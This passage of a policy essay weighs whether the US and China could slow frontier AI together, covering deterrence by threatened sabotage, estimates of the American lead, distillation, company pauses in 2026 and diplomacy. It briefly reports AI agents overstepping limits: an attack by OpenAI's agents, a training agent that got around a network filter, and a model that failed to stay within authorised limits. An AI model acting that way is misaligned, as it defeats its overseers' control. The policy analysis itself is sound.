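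A Chinese government with these beliefs would see an American project as a threat to its existence, particularly if superintelligence could disable its nuclear weapons. It might bomb data centres or chip factories before the project was finished and hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid this danger. If China didn't realise what superintelligence could do, the United States would have no need to race against it. If the United States kept its progress secret, China might not react in time, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. If China thought it could win, it might not attack, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security wouldn't help, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing American work.

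A project that escaped attack would still have to control an AI that could defeat any army, including its owner's. The AI would have to improve extremely fast to gain a decisive advantage before others could match it, and methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power at home, and Americans might lose the democracy it was meant to protect.

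Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

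The obvious objection is that these payoffs assume what the argument has to prove, since a country that gets only 2 from winning alone already regards victory as nearly worthless. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational government would go ahead. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, even though doing so may kill everyone.

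But an agreement could lower the 20 percent. If inspections brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, the same government would do better to hold back. The 10 percent risk from going ahead covers only loss of control. If the project also had, say, a 12 percent chance of starting an equally disastrous war, the total risk of going ahead would be about 21 percent. This is a good answer to people who want to race for a decisive advantage, provided they take loss of control or war seriously.

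This argument is a weaker answer to someone who only wants better defences against cyberattacks. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from most civilian AI. These claims were easier to believe in 2024. Commercial models now do a growing share of AI research, so companies could approach superintelligence by improving their products, without anyone launching a Manhattan Project to build it.

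### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes that countries could restrain each other without trust. If one country got close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the attacker would be destroyed in return.

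*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly serious forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or disrupting the supply of chips. It suggests that countries may end up deterring one another with such threats by default. Ideally, nobody would have to carry out the threats, because each country would avoid provocative projects.

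The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability d and leaves a lone racer with 0. In the first table, the racer's average payoff falls from 5 to 5(1 − d), which is less than 4 if d is above one fifth. So sabotage could deter a country even if it usually failed. The threat also works on a government that thinks the warnings about AI are nonsense, as long as it believes its rival would carry out the sabotage.

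AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress, which is probably the most serious objection to MAIM. A country that misses a rival's breakthrough will make its threat too late, and one that wrongly believes a breakthrough has happened may attack for nothing. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because a government normally retaliates after an attack, which it can hardly miss. Under MAIM, it would have to strike first, in peacetime, based on guesses about a rival's research.

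Supporters can reply that a country doesn't need to know exactly how capable a rival's AI is. Huge data centres are hard to hide, and spies can track chip purchases, electricity use and the movements of researchers. These methods work fairly well for detecting a new project that needs a giant building, but badly for detecting a better algorithm running in a known data centre. Even OpenAI missed an attack by its own agents in July, and a foreign intelligence service would often have to notice more than the company did.

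In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience would help even if countries had poor intelligence about their rivals, because a country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would lose less if the rival cheated. It would then need less confidence in its rival to hold back, and would have less reason to bomb a data centre on suspicion.

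## What rivals would do if one country or company slowed alone

A country deciding whether to slow down alone needs to know how far ahead it is and how fast its rival would move in the meantime. Game theorists can assume values for both, but for the United States and China, several groups have tried to measure the lead, and there is some evidence about how much China's speed depends on America's. Amodei's plan for pacing depends on these quantities. He accepts, in a passage Qian quotes, that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

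### How far ahead is the United States?

The usual estimate is that the best Chinese AI models are about seven months behind the best American ones. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four months to 14, the longest coming in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4.

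A three-year average is a rough guide to the gap at any one time. Epoch's model data run to December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet beaten OpenAI's o3, which was by then eight months old. The scores are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 is about six points wide. The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so six points is more than five months of progress.

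Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models three to nine months behind American ones. NDTV reported that AISI found leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's benchmark results seemed to show that China had caught up, though scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, warned against taking them at face value. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that American and British officials had tested the model's cyber abilities and put it about six months behind. By November the gap may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months, because Washington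 had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

All these figures are based on released models. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to its estimate of the American lead, bringing it to about nine months. The two months are the writer's guess, but adjusting the estimate upward is clearly right.

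If American companies have recently sped up, the time since they reached China's present level can be shorter than the time China will need to reach theirs. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long China will take to catch up, which is harder to measure than how far behind it is now.

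### Why the gap isn't larger

American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese companies, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute. It also estimated that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. ChinaTalk, which reports these figures, notes that there is little evidence for the second estimate. IFP relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.

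Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why distillation saves so much compute. American companies now spend over half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. A company that trains on the resulting model's answers can skip much of this trial and error. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, though this doesn't show how much distillation helps frontier models. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

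The article also cites Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan agrees with IFP, but he has written for IFP, so his view may not be independent confirmation.

Copying outputs is only one way a follower benefits. ChinaTalk calls the broader pattern "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower can buy training data and practice tasks for less than the leader paid some months earlier. It can also steal secrets or read about methods that others have shown to work. Epoch AI adds that knowledge spreads through gossip and researchers who change jobs. It notes that a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. Merely knowing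 that something is possible can persuade others to work on it.

Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, objects that distillation can only improve a model so far, and that Chinese laboratories have produced real innovations that American researchers recognise. This doesn't contradict IFP, which credits distillation with about half a year of progress and not with the whole of Chinese AI. Some Chinese developers are wary of relying on it too. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to "truly surpass" the original. (Another report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.)

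### A year at half speed

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and runs at half speed for a year, while its rival keeps its pace. In that year, the leader makes six months' worth of normal progress and the rival makes 12. The lead shrinks to one month, and another two months at half speed would eliminate it.

Now suppose the rival learns from the leader's releases. Let f be the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader, and assume that this share slows as much as the leader does. The rival then makes 12 − 6f months of progress in the year, so the leader ends the year 1 + 6f months ahead.

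| Share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader | Rival's progress in the year | Lead after the year | How long the lead lasts at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 12 months | 1 month | 14 months |
| 25 percent | 10.5 months | 2.5 months | About 19 months |
| 50 percent | 9 months | 4 months | 28 months |
| 75 percent | 7.5 months | 5.5 months | 56 months |
| 100 percent | 6 months | 7 months | Indefinitely |

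IFP's estimate fits the 50 percent row if learning from the United States always closes half the gap China would otherwise have. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about seven months behind and would be about 14 months behind if it had to work alone, so learning closes half the gap now. If that proportion held, half of China's progress would come from American progress. But if copying always saves China seven months, however close it gets, an American slowdown wouldn't slow China at all, and the first row is the right one. The 50 percent row seems more plausible, because a rival that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

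The effect would be delayed, though, because Chinese companies could keep learning from models that are already available. A slowdown of only a few months might therefore shrink the lead by nearly as much as the first row implies.

Under the same assumptions, America would probably still be better off stopping the copying before it slowed down, even though China would no longer slow down when America did. The American lead would gradually grow towards 14 months, and a year at half speed would then leave America eight months ahead instead of four.

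The companies are trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and that these defences might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. But ChinaTalk describes resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also doesn't hide what it does. When Claude edits a file on a programmer's computer, anyone with access to that computer can record the edit, run the tests and train another model on whatever worked. Chinese companies have concentrated on this kind of work, which matters most for automating AI research.

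### Limits on development and delays of release

A government could slow companies down by limiting the compute they use to develop new models or how much of their research they automate. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose much of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If sixteen times the compute gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling counts equally, a doubling adds a little over three months. American companies that halved their compute would then fall about three months behind where they would have been, and that gap would not grow as long as their compute kept growing as fast as before.

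This is only partly reassuring, because a limit that delays progress by only three months also gives safety researchers only about three extra months. The delay could also grow as AI takes over more of the research.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer a more selective approach. If automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, the government would encourage companies to shift resources from the most dangerous research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm.

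The other option is to let companies keep building but make them hold each model back for longer before release. Suppose they wait an extra six months. If Chinese companies lose six months of learning as a result, as in ChinaTalk's example, the gap between released models stays at seven months, and the real American lead, which is the gap between China and the best unreleased American models, grows to 13 months. If Chinese companies lose only three months, the gap between released models shrinks to four months, but the real lead still grows, to ten months.

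People who fear a Chinese lead should worry much less about a delay in releasing models than about a limit on developing them. A delay gives defenders time to repair software before criminals get a new model, and it gives testers time to look for problems. But it does less than a limit on development to prevent loss of control, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies, which could use an unreleased model to build the next one. Meanwhile, the best model that anyone can download may be a Chinese one without safeguards.

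### China's own strengths

Qian considers China's engineers, electricity and data poor evidence about the frontier, though people who think China would race ahead during an American slowdown often mention them. This is partly because China is short of advanced chips and many Chinese researchers stay in America. She adds that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. The data that matters is increasingly specialised material for the later stages of training, and Chinese companies still buy much of it abroad. She cites an estimate that these later stages accounted for about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would reach 55 percent by late 2026.

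Her argument has some logic. China already has its engineers and power stations, so the seven-month gap already reflects whatever they contribute. They would have to start contributing much more during a slowdown to change the result.

The US lead in chips might shrink, since China is trying to make its own. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* judged that Huawei could make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but only with wafers from TSMC, which sanctions were cutting off. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was far behind. The essay concluded that China couldn't make enough of its own compute to matter by 2027. That conclusion applies to a slowdown of about a year, not to one that lasts a decade. DeepSeek is already moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If that works, Washington will find it harder to hold China back by restricting chips.

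China's efficiency is also serious counter-evidence. AI Under Heaven says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and mentions DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention method. If Chinese companies could keep getting more out of each chip than their rivals, they would need neither American models nor as many American chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts they can, according to ChinaTalk, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and so has at least as good a chance of finding such improvements. American companies can also use what the Chinese publish. But a company that can't buy enough chips has more reason to look for efficiency gains, and outsiders can't easily tell how large each side's gains have been.

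The best evidence against complacency is probably AISI's finding that the gap for open-weight models narrowed between 2025 and the first part of 2026, despite export controls. Open models also spread quickly, so one Chinese company's progress helps the others. McGuire noted the White House's claim that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories. If so, even China's most impressive model depended on the United States, though the White House and Moonshot's rivals both have an interest in believing this.

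A lack of money may also limit China's response. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The Chinese government could make up the difference if it decided that an American slowdown was its chance to win, and the estimates above don't allow for that.

### The company pauses of 2026

Companies have already slowed down alone for short periods, as OpenAI did twice. After the July attack, it stopped part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, paused all other training, testing and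 use of its most capable models with tools, and promised to resume only with better safeguards.

The pauses presumably slowed OpenAI somewhat. Reuters reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Yet by the end of November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the two companies' changes of pace were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

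Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, Amodei announced on 30 November. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, Freedom Bunker reported. Smaller research projects continue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company is training its sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

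Amodei called six weeks a "substantial" delay. According to the Associated Press, he said the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. He had previously said Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes that remark, is sceptical of the new delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and the company had already told investors in October that it was postponing a training run by more than a month. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November.

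Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

Its competitors mostly carried on:

- Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.
- Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, Mark Zuckerberg said in September, but ETV Bharat reported that he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.
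- Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, a few weeks before he endorsed Amodei's call.
- Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases, but because it had lost access to chips.

So the slowing that did occur had other causes, but the episodes are too short to show that rivals never follow. A model released in October results from decisions made months earlier, so Google would probably have released its models whatever OpenAI did in September. A competitor would need time to hire people and buy chips to take advantage of a pause, and would need to know that the pause was real before joining it. OpenAI's pauses were also responses to its own failures, so rivals had no promise to match. Six weeks at one American company also provide very little evidence about what Beijing would do if the whole American industry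 slowed down for a year.

The pauses count against the claim that a company can't slow down at all without falling behind. Two companies in very close competition each stopped important work for weeks, and both were still at the frontier in December.

### How large a lead would be enough?

David Sacks says that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". If every month counted equally, the United States could never give up any of its lead. Qian noticed this in Washington when she asked how far ahead is far enough. She thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Tests keep showing that Chinese models are behind, but people then mention that China's open models are popular or that it puts AI to use faster. Those things matter for business, but they don't measure how long China would need to build a model as capable as America's best, so no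 result on a frontier test can settle the worry.

A government can answer her question for a particular slowdown if it decides how large a lead it wants at the end. Suppose the United States wants to be three months ahead after a year at half speed. If China's pace is independent of America's, the year would shrink the lead by six months, so the United States would need to start nine months ahead. If half of China's pace depends on America's, the lead would shrink by only three months, and starting six months ahead would be enough. If ChinaTalk is right about unreleased models, the United States is about nine months ahead now, so it could slow down for that year without any agreement and still finish at least three months ahead.

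However, a year at half speed delays AI by only six months, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research. To gain one year, American companies would have to work at half speed for two. That would shrink their lead by 12 months if China's pace is independent of America's, or by six if half of China's pace depends on America. With a nine-month lead, the United States could do that alone only if China relies on it that heavily. Gaining two years would use up the whole lead in either case, so China would have to slow down as well.

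## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept joint limits

Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to a joint slowdown before it mattered whether anyone could verify compliance. By early December 2026, they had agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but neither had agreed to any limits on its developers.

### What Beijing says officially

The Chinese government says publicly that AI needs safeguards and that countries should work them out together, preferably through the United Nations. By 2024 Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent loss of human control, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as AI acting in unintended ways that its developers cannot reverse. Xi Jinping has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, according to Free Press Journal. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva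 in July 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is pessimistic. Trump opposes "globalist regulation", so the two governments disagree about where to negotiate, even before discussing what the rules should be.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, China published an updated AI safety framework, written by a state standards body under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the framework describes a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and warns that the technology "may exceed human anticipation and control". That is very close to Amodei's worry, but a warning in a standards document doesn't oblige any company to slow down.

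The same day, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the American executives' concerns. He replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. He didn't comment directly on the proposal to slow down, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*. Beijing has therefore never formally rejected a joint slowdown, which Washington has never offered.

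China could probably make its companies slow down if its leaders wanted to. It already has strict rules for AI and said in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, recently warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and critical infrastructure. But according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, the leadership treats control at home and competition abroad as separate matters and is still unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

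### The charge that pacing is a Cold War plan

State media went further than the Foreign Ministry. The newspaper China Daily called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The tabloid Global Times accused Amodei of following a Cold War script in which the United States first chokes off China's development to widen the gap, then opens conditional talks about slowing down.

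That summary of Amodei's plan is hostile but has some basis, since he does want to keep both the export controls and a large lead. However, like Trump's reply to Coxon, the charge has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Li Yuhua's Huxiu commentary, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), makes the most detailed case for suspicion of joint limits. Its title calls the slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in 206 BC where the host was expected to have his guest murdered. Li thinks each American company has a selfish reason to slow down. Anthropic would profit if its safety methods became the industry standard, while OpenAI needs time to earn back its enormous investments. Li argues that if a joint slowdown relied on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, existing American standards could become the template for international rules and limit how far China could catch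 up. If China refused to join, it would be blamed for rejecting responsibility for global safety.

Li isn't writing for the government, but his worry about standards is reasonable. American negotiators could address it by letting Chinese researchers help design the tests from the start. Even China Daily, in the same editorial, wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

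### The experts in Hong Kong

In early December, Chinese AI experts discussed the American calls for a slowdown at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should make AI trustworthy and not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and the market, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace.

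But Gao said restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those are roughly the systems that Amodei and the AISI directors fear. Although Gao rejected a general slowdown, he might accept a limit on recursive self-improvement, depending on how negotiators worded it.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, pointed out that this approach is difficult because a company may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a rule covering only models known to be dangerous would come too late, and regulators would have to restrict some models that turn out to be harmless. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Xue also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry.

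Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and wanted the law to require companies to report incidents. His analogy supports more restraint than he seems to want. Regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before any airline can carry passengers in it, and in March 2019 China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. An AI regulator with the same powers could hold back a model for months.

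None of these men speaks for the Chinese government, though Gao advises it. Their views suggest what Beijing might be willing to discuss. They all saw room for safety cooperation with the United States, particularly through the dialogue and incident channel the two governments had announced in September.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Earlier talks went badly. After Joe Biden and Xi discussed AI in California in 2023, American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so,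 in November 2024 both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. The Ukrainian site LB.ua reported that on 20 September, in New York, American officials proposed to a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

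The two sides described the result of that week's Washington summit differently. The White House said they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and another high-level exchange by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

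Scott Bessent also said in his 10 November speech that he expected the countries to share good practice for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

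Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel can work, both governments would need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Gong also wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

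Even a good reporting law wouldn't cover what companies fail to notice. OpenAI learned of its agents' July attack from the victim, so it couldn't have warned its own government in time, let alone Beijing.

Political quarrels could also close the channel just when it is needed. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore the line in November 2023, but there was little actual contact, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. (Military officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, but those talks are separate from the AI dialogue.)

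There is no public sign that the promised follow-up meeting on AI has taken place. The South China Morning Post, which Free Press Journal cites, reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have met about AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did meet there, and Trump says they agreed on "joint guardrails", so the White House could claim that the exchange happened. Nobody has published a text of those guardrails.

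Chris McGuire, the former American official who discussed Kimi K3, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can currently achieve. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to stop. The dialogue could still help each government understand the risks, and rivals who both fear a catastrophe are more likely to want an agreement.

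### Export controls as an obstacle and as leverage

Amodei and others who want both export controls and an agreement face the objection that each makes the other harder to get. The 2024 talks are the best evidence, since the controls gave the Chinese delegation a grievance and something else to talk about. An offer of joint restraint can also weaken the controls, because Washington needs its allies' help to enforce them. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that a new measure to limit China's access to chips, which Amodei supports, faces opposition in the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Dutch politicians would presumably find it harder to justify the lost sales if Washington treated Beijing as a partner in safety.

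The reply is that controls give the United States bargaining power, because it can offer China chips that China wants. If McGuire is right that the hope of catching up makes China harder to deal with, controls that weakened that hope might also help.

In late 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Each country eased its own controls to get relief from the other's, so the deal doesn't show that either would accept limits on its AI to get controls lifted.

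Bargaining power is also useless to those who, like Amodei, refuse to use it. The Trump administration licensed the H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue rather than a promise about safety. A longer lead may also backfire, because in Roussel and colleagues' model it makes the follower less willing to pause.

The objection therefore seems right about Amodei's plan, but weaker against a proposal to trade the controls for limits on AI. Washington could offer to lift specific restrictions in return for specific limits. It would have to do so in stages, because China could restart a paused project after receiving the chips, and the United States couldn't take them back.

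The controls haven't prevented every agreement, since Washington and Beijing made the nuclear promise of 2024 and set up the incident channel of 2026 while the controls were in force. But those agreements required almost no concessions, and a limit on frontier development would require large ones from both sides.

### What the public wants

American voters seem more willing to slow AI development than their president, although their answers depend heavily on the question. In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to win its technological competition with China. Asked to choose, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent wanted to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.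 But 79 percent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

People can hold both views as long as the rules don't make the country lose its lead. The question about rules didn't mention China, so the answers can't show what people would choose if the rules did. A pollster could find out by telling a randomly chosen half of the respondents that China would keep developing AI, then comparing their answers with the other half's. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did ask about the rivalry. Respondents leaned slightly towards investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and also towards cooperating with China to avoid an arms race.

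The 64 percent figure in the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults combined people who wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable with people who never wanted it developed at all. The two groups might well disagree about a treaty that would let development resume.

Voters may care more about their electricity bills than about catastrophic risk from AI. Li notes that Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, attacked his Republican opponent over the effect of data centres on household bills. Such complaints could slow the industry, but they wouldn't push anyone towards an agreement with China.

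Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to limit AI than American leaders do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, so its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the Chinese population, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026.

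### Britain's Manchester Compact

The United States and China are barely talking, and Britain has offered to mediate. In 2027 it will hold the rotating presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both countries. Andy Burnham told reporters in September that Britain's relationships with Washington, Beijing and the European Union could make it an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the UN he promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", NDTV reported.

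By 30 November the plan had become the Manchester Compact. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles:

- People stay in control of AI systems, and can spot problems and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts can assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

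AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham hopes to have an agreement ready for the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law.

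Al Bayan notes that the compact doesn't aim to stop AI development and is so far only a British proposal that binds nobody. Its four principles include no limit on speed, compute or capability, and no penalty for a company or country that ignores them. This makes the compact much easier to accept than Amodei's waiting period or any of the draft treaties, but a government could sign it and still let its companies go as fast as before.

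Some joint limits should be acceptable to both powers. Bessent has already endorsed human control, and Gong wants mandatory incident reports. Independent assessment would be harder to agree on, because China would have to let outsiders examine its best models, and Trump dislikes international regulation of any kind.

In September, all G20 members, including China, also committed themselves in nearly the opposite direction by backing American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* says the principles focus on demonstrated harms, not hypothetical ones. By that standard, governments could make rules about cyberattacks now, but a permanent loss of control over AI would remain hypothetical until it was too late to regulate.

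Few people seem to know what form the compact will take. Politico's sources, as relayed in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, expect Burnham to avoid any big move in Miami and start private talks instead. One described the plan as something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could share testing methods and perhaps make safety checks a condition of selling AI in its members' markets. But nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and they could keep using their most powerful models internally. In December, Krasodomski (2026) made a similar argument in the policy institute Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI*, writing that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board.

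The timetable is also slow compared with the technology. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown about fivefold by the time the leaders meet in Manchester.

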